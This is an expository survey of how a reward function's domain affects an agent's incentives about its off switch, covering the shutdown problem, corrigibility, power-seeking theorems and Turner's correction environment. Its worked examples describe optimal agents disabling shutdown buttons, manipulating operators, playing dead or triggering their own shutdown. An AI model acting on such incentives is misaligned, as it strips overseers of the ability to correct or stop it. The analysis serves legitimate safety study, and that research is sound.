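# How the Domain of a Reward Function Shapes an Agent's Incentives Around Shutdown

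## Rewards, their domains and the shutdown problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback, supplied by a *reward function*. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses a similar function called a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *domain* of either function is the set of things to which it assigns numbers. For example, a reward function may score the state of the world at each moment, the agent's actions, or the whole course of events from start to finish.

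A reward function's domain, the set of things it scores, affects how an agent that maximises the function will treat its own off switch. Depending on the domain and the rewards assigned, the agent may have a reason to keep itself running, to get itself shut down, or to leave the decision to the people in charge. Most of the theory concerns perfect maximisers, and much of it is about a small puzzle called the shutdown problem.

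### An agent that acts step by step

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, time runs in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, a full description of the agent's situation at that moment, and the agent chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

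A *history*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the sequence of everything that happens from the first step to the last. Often the agent cannot see the full state and has only an *observation*, such as a camera image or a sensor reading. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, and lets the probability of the next observation depend on all earlier observations and actions.

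The agent's aim is to maximise its expected *return*. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by two steps counts for 0.81 of its immediate value. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the histories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

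Some tasks end and others continue indefinitely. To cover both with one formula, the textbook treats the end of a task as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero at every step. This convention is harmless in a board game, but it matters much more when someone can end the task by turning the agent off, because it then assigns a reward of zero to being off.

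### What a reward function can score

Six domains recur in the literature. In the table below, s is a state, a is an action, s′ is the next state, o is an observation and T is the last step. The examples involve a machine that makes items.

| Domain | Form | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| States | R(s) | 1 at each step at which the machine is running |
| State-action pairs | R(s, a) | 1 for giving the "make" command while the machine is running |
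| Transitions | R(s, a, s′) | 1 whenever the stock is one item larger after the step than before it |
| Final state only | R(s_T), with 0 at every earlier step | The number of items in stock at the end |
| Observation histories | U(o₁, …, o_T) | A score for the whole sequence of camera images |
| Action-observation histories | U(o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T) | A score for the images together with the commands the machine gave |

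The textbook uses chess as its example of a reward given only at the end. The agent gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any position before the game is over.

The first three forms are *Markovian*, meaning the reward depends only on the most recent transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) allows all three as reward functions and excludes any that depend on history. A function of states is a special case of a function of state-action pairs, in which the reward doesn't depend on the action. A function of state-action pairs is likewise a special case of a function of transitions, in which the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

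In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the choice among these three domains "usually a formality" when the purpose is to model a task, because a reward on states can depend on transitions if auxiliary states are added to record which transition has just taken place. They note an exception when a reward function is inferred from data. An observer may have no data about the auxiliary states, and choosing the narrower domain then amounts to assuming that the true reward does not vary with the next state, which may be false.

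Within one fixed environment, the next state also drops out of the calculation for another reason. Rewards affect an action's value only through their expectation, which depends only on s and a. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same expectation as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the same policies are optimal. If the probability of reaching the state worth 2 rises to 0.9, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that agree in expectation in one environment can differ by any amount wherever the transition probabilities change. These probabilities change when an operator becomes more or less likely to press a shutdown button.

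*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) treats the three domains separately. It compares two sets of transition probabilities over the same states and actions, and calls them equivalent for a given domain if every reward function with that domain makes the same actions optimal in every state under both. The labels on states and actions stay fixed, which rules out the trick with auxiliary states. Claims about domains in general should also be read with the state description fixed. The difference between two domains is real under a fixed description, although adding more information to the state can remove it.

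Utilities over whole histories go further, since the score can depend on any pattern across time. Bowling and colleagues worked out what it takes to get back from such a utility to a reward paid step by step. They begin with an agent's preferences over probability distributions over histories. If these satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then some utility function u over histories represents them. One can always define the reward for a new transition t after a history h as the resulting change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), but this reward depends on the entire past. For a Markovian reward they need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In the undiscounted case it runs as follows. Take two histories, each with probability one half, and a transition that must come before one of them. The agent has to be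 indifferent as to which of the two it precedes, however much better one history is than the other. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and only those, allow the decomposition

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where the discount may vary with the transition.

A preference for exactly one item violates the fifth axiom. The first item is good and the second is bad, so no fixed reward per item can express this preference. If the state includes a count of the items so far, a step-by-step reward can express it by giving 1 for the first item and −1 for the second.

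*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, from Markovian rewards to arbitrary functions of whole trajectories. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of the resulting order is tractable to optimise in general. Arguments about agents with arbitrary history utilities therefore cover a very wide class of goals, many of which nobody knows how to train a system towards.

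The last two rows of the table differ only when two histories contain identical images but different commands from the machine. A utility over observation histories must give both histories the same score, while a utility over action-observation histories can give them different scores. As with states, this difference disappears if each observation includes a record of the action before it.

### Domain, horizon and uncertainty

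Two other properties of an agent are easily confused with the domain of its reward function. One is the *horizon*, or how far ahead the agent looks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) separates the two by defining a goal as a reward function R paired with a discount γ. A goal is *myopic* when γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. The paper reserves the term *non-consequentialist* for myopic goals whose reward depends only on the current state and action. A myopic agent with a reward on transitions still has an incentive to influence the very next state. An agent with a reward on actions can also look far ahead. For example, a machine that earns 1 for each "make" command and has a discount close to 1 has a reason to remain able to give commands.

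The other property is how much the agent knows about its reward function. It may know the function exactly, or it may only assign probabilities to several candidates. The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has an agent of the second kind. In Hudson's summary, an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility without being sure what that utility is will accept shutdown, because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. This argument doesn't require a new domain, since it applies whether the human's utility is defined over states or over histories. Uncertainty about the reward function is also distinct from uncertainty about the world, because an agent can know its reward function perfectly and still not know whether somebody is about to press a shutdown button.

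### The shutdown problem

MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is easy to turn off whatever its goals, because it does not know that people can shut it down and has no means of stopping them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts it with an agent that does know and can interfere, for example by disabling its off switch, copying itself to other servers, or making promises and threats. Whether that agent shuts down depends partly on its goals. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to illustrate that many goals favour staying on, because the agent achieves more of them that way.

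The shutdown problem, as Thornley states it, is to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

The three conditions are hard to meet together. A machine that does nothing meets the first two but is useless, while a competent maximiser meets the third but may well break the second by preventing or causing a press of the button. To study that risk, Thornley considers situations with three available actions: *Leave* lets people decide about the button, *Prevent* lowers the probability of a press, and *Cause* raises it. The agent in this model has preferences over histories and lotteries over histories, and the model includes no reward function. Thornley is describing an agent after training, whereas the reward function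 in an ordinary MDP is the one developers use to train it. The trained agent's preferences can differ from that reward function.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an ideal broader than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. The paper uses the shutdown button as a small, formal model of this ideal and proves theorems about utility functions that value shutdown too little or too highly. Its utility function, U(a₁, o, a₂), scores a first action, an observation that shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and a second action, so its domain is short action-observation histories. Thornley's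 agent likewise has preferences over whole sequences of states and actions, and both versions of the puzzle therefore leave the domain about as wide as it can be.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not accept the second condition as it stands. The paper replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind, restricts the problem to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, because encouraging people to turn an agent off need not be a fault if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This is a fair point about what people should want from an agent, but the ban is still worth keeping for the study of incentives. A reward function that makes shutdown attractive can lead an agent to abandon its task or, as Soares and colleagues warn, to misbehave on purpose so that its programmers will press the button.

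### The button example

A decision problem with four steps is enough to show how the incentive arises. A machine makes items, and an operator has a button that turns it off for good. At step 1 the machine chooses among three actions:

- *Work* makes 1 item and leaves the button alone.
- *Disable* makes nothing at step 1, and the button is dead from then on.
- *Press* makes nothing at step 1, and the machine is off from step 2.

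If the machine worked, the operator presses the button with probability 1/2 before step 2 and has no later chance to press it. A machine that is still on makes 1 item in each of steps 2, 3 and 4.

Let the reward be 1 per item and 0 for every step at which the machine is off, with no discounting. The machine knows all of this, including the operator's probability of pressing. Four histories are possible:

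| Action at step 1 | Operator | Items at steps 1 to 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | does not press | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Work | presses | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Disable | has no working button | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Press | has no say | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The expected return of Work is 2.5, the average of 4 and 1. Disable returns 3 for certain, and Press returns 0, so the optimal policy is to disable the button.

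The reward function contains no term for being on or for the button. Staying on has value only because the machine must be on to make items. The machine therefore has an *instrumental incentive* to disable the button, a reason to do something because it helps to achieve something else that the agent values. The machine gives up an item at step 1 to secure the later ones, which makes the example harsher than Thornley's basic situation, in which the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button.

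The machine's choice depends on the probability of shutdown and the length of the task. Suppose the operator presses the button with probability p, and n steps remain after the first. Work is then worth 1 + (1 − p)n and Disable is worth n, so Disable is worth more exactly when pn is greater than 1. The product pn is the expected number of items lost through shutdown, and 1 is the number given up to prevent that loss. With n = 3, Disable is worth more when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/4, Work is worth 3.25 and Disable is worth 3, so the machine leaves the button alone, but only because disabling it would lose more items than it would save on average. With n = 100, Disable is worth more as soon as p is above 1/100.

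*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a general form of the argument for agents that cannot see the full state and must act on their beliefs about it. Turning off yields zero reward from then on, so its value is 0, and an optimal agent refuses to turn off whenever continuing has positive expected value under its beliefs. The value of 0 for Press in the button example is likewise the value of turning off.

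Hudson describes a similar case on a grid, where an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. The optimal behaviour is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent does best to detour and push the disabling button first. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it does best to go back and trigger requests that would not otherwise have occurred.

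The reward of 1 per item can be defined on any of the six domains, provided that the state or the observations record the items. The function can give the reward for a state in which an item has just appeared, for the action or transition that made it, or for the final stock, and a history utility can count the total. The returns in the table are the same in each case, and the agent still disables the button. Any difference between the domains must come from what else the function scores, starting with the off state, which has so far had a reward of zero.

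## Rewards over states: what being switched off is worth

A reward function over states has to assign a number to being off. In the button example that number was 0, and the machine disabled its button. Suppose instead that each step spent off is worth v and nothing else changes.

If the machine chooses Work, its total reward is 4 when the operator leaves it on and 1 + 3v when the operator turns it off, so Work is worth 2.5 + 1.5v on average. Disable is still worth 3 because the machine is never off. Press is worth 3v because the machine spends three steps in the off state and gets no other reward.

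| Value of each step off | Work | Disable | Press | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | Disable |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Work or Disable |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Work |
| 5/3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Work or Press |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 6 | Press |

Work beats Disable when v is above 1/3, and it beats Press when v is below 5/3. The machine therefore disables the button if v is below 1/3 and turns itself off if v is above 5/3. It strictly prefers to leave the decision to the operator only when v is between 1/3 and 5/3.

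### How wide the safe range is

The middle of the range is v = 1, which is exactly what the machine earns per step while running. At that value a press costs the machine nothing and gains it nothing, and the only thing that still counts is the item it gives up by tampering. The range has some width because tampering is expensive. Suppose that either form of tampering, Disable or Press, costs k items at step 1 instead of one. Disable is then worth 4 − k and Press is worth 1 − k + 3v, and Work is strictly best when

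1 − 2k/3 < v < 1 + 2k/3.

With k = 1, this gives the limits of 1/3 and 5/3. With k = 0.1, the range narrows to about 0.93 to 1.07. If tampering carries no penalty (k = 0), the range shrinks to v = 1, where all three actions are worth 4 and the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the button alone.

Longer tasks also narrow the range. If the operator presses with probability p and n steps remain after the first, the limits become 1 − k/(pn) and 1 + k/((1 − p)n). For k = 1, p = 1/2 and n = 100, they are 0.98 and 1.02. When presses are rare, the limits are unevenly spaced around 1. With p = 1/100, the lower limit falls to 0, while the upper one is about 1.01. An operator who rarely uses the button can therefore safely undervalue the off state, but overvaluing it by 2% is enough to make the machine press the button itself.

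The range of safe values also depends on the machine's productivity. Suppose a better machine makes 2 items per step from step 2 onwards. With k = 1, the safe values lie between 4/3 and 8/3, so a designer who left v at 1 would again have a machine that disables its button. If materials run short and the machine averages only 0.2 items per step, the upper limit drops to about 0.87, and with v = 1 the machine turns itself off. A fixed v is right only as long as the designers know what running is worth to the machine. Utility indifference, described in a later section, replaces the fixed number with compensation that changes with the value of continuing.

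If the state records whether the button works, designers could also subtract d from the reward for each step on which it doesn't. With v back at 0, Disable is then worth 3 − 3d, so Work is the best action if d is above 1/6. But a machine that can talk the operator out of pressing the button, again giving up one item, still gets the full 3 because the button works. The designers would have to recognise in advance every state in which the machine has escaped shutdown, and penalise them all.

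### Adding a constant to the reward

When every history has the same number of rewarded steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is optimal, because all returns shift by the same amount. But if the constant applies only while the machine is on, it can change which policy is optimal. A charge for running costs or a per-step penalty meant to make the machine hurry would have this form.

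| Reward | Work | Disable | Press | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with off worth 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | Disable |
| 2 less for each step on, with off still worth 0 | −2.5 | −5 | −2 | Press |
| 2 less for each step, on or off | −5.5 | −5 | −8 | Disable |

In the middle row, Work returns −4 if the operator leaves the machine on and −1 if the operator presses the button, which averages −2.5. Press returns −2, because it loses 2 at step 1 and gets 0 after that. The machine therefore presses its own button, even though the value of an item and the way the button works haven't changed. Subtracting 2 from each off step as well restores the original ranking.

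The middle row is equivalent to the case v = 2, because subtracting 2 from the reward for each on step and leaving the off reward at 0 ranks the actions in the same order as leaving the on rewards alone and giving a reward of 2 for each off step. Subtracting 1 instead would put the machine inside the safe range, with Work at 0 and the other two actions at −1. The ranking depends on the gap between the on and off rewards, but the textbook convention of zero reward after a task ends makes it easy to overlook the off reward when adjusting the on reward.

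### Death in universal artificial intelligence

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same effect in AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI models its environment with *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. After each action the agent expects a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. If the probabilities of all possible percepts add up to only 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it sees and does nothing more.

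They compare this with a more familiar model, in which death is an absorbing state with the same reward at every step. They prove that the missing probability affects the value of every policy exactly as a death state with a reward of 0 would. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards weighted by their probabilities, and the steps spent in the death state add only zeros, so removing them doesn't change the sum. An agent of this kind therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even though nobody specified that value.

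Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its environment and always has some action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are bounded and never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death. If they are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The theorems don't cover actions that carry only some risk of death. For these, the button example shows that the probability of shutdown and what the agent gives up to prevent it also matter.

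Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI, an agent that has to learn about its environment, can never increase its belief that the environment is dangerous relative to its belief in an otherwise identical safe one. The only evidence of danger would be its own death, which it cannot learn from. Its estimate of the probability of death along the course of action it actually follows tends to 0, whatever the true probability is, though it may still believe that actions it has never tried are fatal. Such an agent would have less and less reason to give up reward for protection against shutdown while following that course, but only because it had come to underestimate the risk.

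Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using the effect as a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself, and would do so once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Other tripwires rely on an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent might find a way round. This one would have no such condition. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its own operation is a hard design problem.

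Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, object that this "suicidal" optimal agent is fairly safe but shuts itself down instead of doing anything useful. They study a wider class of agents that may do some work before eventually shutting down, and ask whether these agents still shut down after a small change in the environment. Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches it in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as the policy doesn't "play dead".

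An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Gunter and colleagues measure the similarity of states by their rewards and by where they lead, and on this measure a fake off state can be arbitrarily close to the real one. Without the proviso, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down. This is a problem for any attempt to tune v, because the agent also receives the reward for being off in any other state that the function scores as off.

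### Survival bias in imitation learning

Researchers had met the same problem in trained systems unrelated to off switches. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed that these algorithms implicitly give a reward of 0 to everything after an episode ends. If D is the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1, then one common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and gives the agent an incentive to keep the episode going, while another, log D, is never positive and gives it an incentive to finish early.

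The worked example has three states, and the expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a fully trained discriminator, the reward is about 0.3 for the opening move, about 0.477 for the final move, and about 0 for the step back. The expert's route then returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more imitation reward by delaying the finish than by copying the expert.

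In one of their experiments, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the agent saw no demonstrations. An untrained discriminator gave 0.5 for every action in every state, so each step earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached episode rewards of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It could have learned nothing from the constant reward except to stay in the episode. On robot-arm tasks that called for speed, the never-negative reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

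Allowing the reward to take either sign did not solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by also learning a reward for the state after the end, v in the notation above, from the expert's demonstrations. Because v recurs forever, ending the episode adds γv/(1 − γ) to the return, which is 99v at γ = 0.99. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) named the two errors *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and took a more favourable view of rewards with both signs, finding them unbiased.

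These agents had no operator or shutdown button, and their episodes ended because a robot fell over or the agent finished a task. The experiments are good evidence that trained agents respond to the relative value of an ending, but they do not show an agent resisting a person.

### Turner's correction environment

So far the outcome has depended on a single number, and in the button example there was always some value of v at which the machine behaved. Correction is harder than shutdown because people may want to redirect an agent in several different ways. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, built a small environment to study this in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who formulated the classical axioms of expected utility.

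An episode lasts ten steps, and the reward depends only on the final state. There are three places, A, B and C, and the agent starts at B. At the first step it can disable the correction mechanism and then move freely among the three places until the episode ends. If it does anything else, people correct it, and from then on it follows a new policy that takes it to a place they choose, say A. The agent knows all this in advance.

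Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies does not disable the mechanism, and *strictly corrigible* if none of them disables it. Ideally, an agent would be strictly corrigible to all three corrections (to A, B and C) and still have goals of its own.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place and ignores whether the agent was corrected. If people would correct the agent to C, accepting gives R(C), while disabling gives the highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C), because the agent can then go wherever it likes. Strict corrigibility requires

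R(C) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C)),

which is impossible, since a number cannot be greater than a maximum that includes it. Weak corrigibility to C requires only that R(C) equal the maximum. For the agent to be weakly corrigible to all three corrections at once, each of R(A), R(B) and R(C) has to equal the maximum, so all three are the same. Only a constant reward does this, and with a constant reward every policy is optimal, including the one that disables the mechanism.

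For example, suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2. The agent allows a correction that sends it to A, where it would have gone anyway. If people would send it to C, it disables the mechanism, because A is worth more. As Turner remarks, if people can correct such an agent to go where they want, it already wanted to go there. This defeats the purpose of correction, which is to let people change their minds about what the agent should do.

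If the reward can also depend on whether the agent was corrected, strict corrigibility becomes possible. It is enough for every place to be worth more after a correction than any place is worth after disabling. If a corrected agent gets 5 added to the rewards above, the three places are worth 8, 6 and 7 after a correction and at most 3 after disabling, so the agent accepts any correction. But suppose people would leave the agent alone by default, and it can manipulate them into correcting it. If an uncorrected agent gets no such bonus, it does best to manipulate them. The machine with v = 2 has the same problem.

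The two cases fail for the same reason. A reward on final states fixes one ranking of those states, which stays the same when the environment changes. The agent should end up corrected exactly when people mean to correct it. But an agent with a fixed ranking either prefers being corrected, prefers not being corrected, or is indifferent, regardless of what people intend. Turner concludes that strict corrigibility to many different policies would require incoherent preferences over lotteries of final states.

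In the comments on the post, one reader proposed a design based on the remaining possibility, exact equality. It adds a third kind of state, in which the agent has neither disabled the mechanism nor received a correction. It ranks the disabled states lowest and compensates the agent so that a correction leaves its total reward unchanged. The agent would then have no reason to disable the mechanism and nothing to gain from manipulation. Turner replied that manipulation would still be among the optimal policies, tied with honest behaviour. The button example has the same tie at v = 1 when tampering carries no penalty.

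Another reader illustrated why a state reward struggles with repeated corrections. An agent stands in a hallway with a switch that can be set to "left" or "right", and it should walk to the end that matches the setting. If people flip the switch twice, the agent passes the same spot walking in opposite directions. No utility that depends only on the agent's position can rise in both directions. One can add the switch to the state, but then the utility also ranks the two settings, and unless it ranks them equally, the agent has a reason to care which one people choose.

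Turner proved the formal result only for one small environment with the reward at the last step. In a note of May 2023, Turner called the post correct in its technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reason was that rewards mostly serve to update a network during training, so a reward function is not a trained system's goal and real policies are not optimal. This limits how far the result applies to trained systems, but the problem remains for a designer who hopes to write down a utility over final states and have an ideal agent maximise it.

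### Preferences about future states

AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more general point in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. An agent with preferences purely over future states chooses among courses of action by how the world will be after they end, usually long after. Byrnes doubts that any such preference can make an agent corrigible, because people's ability to turn an AI off when they want to is a fact about what happens before then.

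Two goals that sound alike illustrate this most clearly. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" is a preference about a future state, and an agent could satisfy it by taking control away from people now and returning it later. "The humans will remain in control" rules this out, but it cannot be reduced to a ranking of world states at some distant date. Byrnes therefore sketches an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on how well the plan fits the idea of people remaining in control, then combines the two scores. Such an agent would still plan ahead and invent things, but its preferences would not be exclusively about the future. Byrnes points out that human preferences aren't either.

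Byrnes presented this partly as a departure from earlier research, which he said had looked for a corrigible utility function over future states. A commenter, ADifferentAnonymous, replied that the earlier papers were not limited to such functions. A paper on indifference methods defines its reward on histories, the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues scores complete histories of its small scenario, and a paper on interruptible agents gives a reward at every step. Byrnes accepted the point and amended the post, but maintained that some leading researchers still expect powerful AI systems to care only about long-term results.

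This is the most damaging reply. If Soares and colleagues could score whole histories and still found no satisfactory utility function, then their difficulty did not come from looking only at final states. Byrnes may be right that a ranking of future states is a poor tool for the job, but a wider domain only allows a better function, which someone still has to find. Another commenter made the same objection, calling the proposal "way too abstract" and asking for a mathematical utility function for "the humans remain in control" in a toy environment. It is also unclear how to combine the two scores. If they are added with fixed weights, enough paperclips can outweigh a loss of human control.

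Even whole histories may be too narrow a domain. A participant in the discussion of Turner's post argued that "humans have control over the AI" is a statement about causes, and so about what would have happened if people had acted differently. Two machines might each make four items while the operator never touches the button, though one would have shut down if the operator had pressed it and the other would have carried on. If this difference doesn't appear in their histories, a utility function over histories must give both machines the same score, even though the operator controls only one.

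Turner's result drew a reply similar to the one to Byrnes. A reader noted that "outcome" can mean either the last state or the entire sequence of events, and that the proof works only for the last state. In the example with A worth 3, a reward on transitions could subtract 10 when the agent disables the mechanism, and the agent would then accept a correction to any of the three places. Turner had dismissed this sort of penalty as "a hacky prohibition", and the reader answered that the proof shows why such prohibitions may be necessary. The penalty applies only to disabling the mechanism, so it does not deter the agent from persuading people not to correct it.

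Hudson describes a more recent proposal that does not use a fixed ranking. It transforms nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself, without loss of performance, by using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent an update without giving anything up. Those predictions depend on the agent's situation, so the transformed goal can respond to changes in the environment, unlike rewards permanently assigned to final states.

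## Utilities over whole histories, and how many goals favour staying on

People who build or regulate an agent may not know what goal it will end up with, but they can still ask what share of possible goals would give it a reason to stay on. That share depends heavily on the utility function's domain. Nearly all goals can favour staying on if the function scores only observation histories, but this tendency can disappear if it also scores actions.

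### Counting the variants of a reward function

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) made this question precise. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, a simple count would be meaningless, so Turner and colleagues take any one reward function on states and look at its *variants*, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. By their definition, most reward functions favour survival over death if, for every reward function, at least as many of its variants favour survival as favour death.

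A simplified game of Pac-Man serves as the example for Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal choice |
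|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is the better choice in four of the six variants. If death is best in a variant, swapping its value with that of either the cherry or the apple produces a variant in which survival is better. No two of these swaps produce the same variant, so at least twice as many variants favour survival as favour death.

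The same argument works with n swaps. Suppose each swap turns any variant that favours death into one that favours survival, and no two results are the same. If a variants strictly favour death, then at least na strictly favour survival, so a is at most 1/(n + 1) of the total. At least n/(n + 1) of the variants therefore favour survival or are indifferent. Turner and colleagues proved the case n = 1, where the guaranteed share is only a half, and Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for any n.

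The later proof requires only that the agent's choice responds in the right way when two outcomes swap values, so it applies to agents that aren't optimal, even one that always picks the worst outcome. A later section covers Krakovna and Kramar (2023), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which extends the argument to trained agents.

### Why shutdown fares badly

In a Markov decision process, being off is usually a terminal state, which leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. That average depends only on the state or cycle of states in which the agent ends up. Being off is one possible ending, and an agent that stays on usually has several others to choose from.

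They prove that most reward functions make it optimal not to end up in any given state of this kind, as long as the agent could settle in at least one other. The agent may still pass through such a state on its way elsewhere. For example, a robot that could stand still for ever in the centre of a room will settle somewhere else under most reward functions, but it may cross the centre to get there. It cannot leave the off state once it is there, so if its best ending is elsewhere, it has to avoid being turned off altogether.

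Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration has an off state and two rooms, with three states in which a surviving agent can settle. The 2021 theorem guarantees that at least half of the variants avoid the off state, and their result raises this to at least three-quarters. For Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

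These counts permute the value of being off along with the other values. The theorem requires all the resulting variants to belong to the set of functions under consideration, but they no longer all do under the textbook convention, which fixes the value of being off at 0. The signs of the other rewards can then determine whether the agent prefers to stay on, as in Martin and colleagues' theorems about AIXI.

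The agent must also look ahead. If the discount γ is 0, it compares only the rewards of the states it can reach in one step, and the off state is as likely as any other to have the highest. Beal and Smith found a similar effect in chess programs that scored positions at random. Programs that searched deeper beat shallower ones because they tended to choose moves that left more moves available later. A branch with more positions at its end has more chances of containing the highest random score.

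Turner and colleagues also define *power* itself. An agent's power in a state is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best return it could get from there, leaving out the reward of the present state and rescaling for the discount:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the optimal value, and E is the average over reward functions R. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers. But an action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more goals. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between states with powers of 3/4 and 2/3, and moving to the less powerful one is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state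 is a detour for most goals.

The count favours staying on only if a machine that stays on still has choices to make, as the button example shows. Its four histories have returns of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a utility function could assign these values to the histories in 24 ways. Disable is optimal in 10 of these, Press in another 10 and Work in 4. Staying on has no advantage here because a machine that is on has nothing left to decide, so Disable and Press each lead to a single history. Work does badly because it is a gamble between two histories, and the average of their values is seldom higher than the larger of the other two values.

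Now suppose the machine can choose whether to make an item or stand idle at each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and the history records whether it is on. Disable then leaves 2³ = 8 possible histories and Press still leaves 1, so at least 8/9 of the variants favour Disable over Press or are indifferent. The theorem still does not compare Disable with Work, because no swap of histories can turn a certain outcome into a gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry they need. If the operator were certain to press the button after Work, Work would also leave only one history, and the 8/9 bound would also apply to Disable over Work.

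### One environment, three domains

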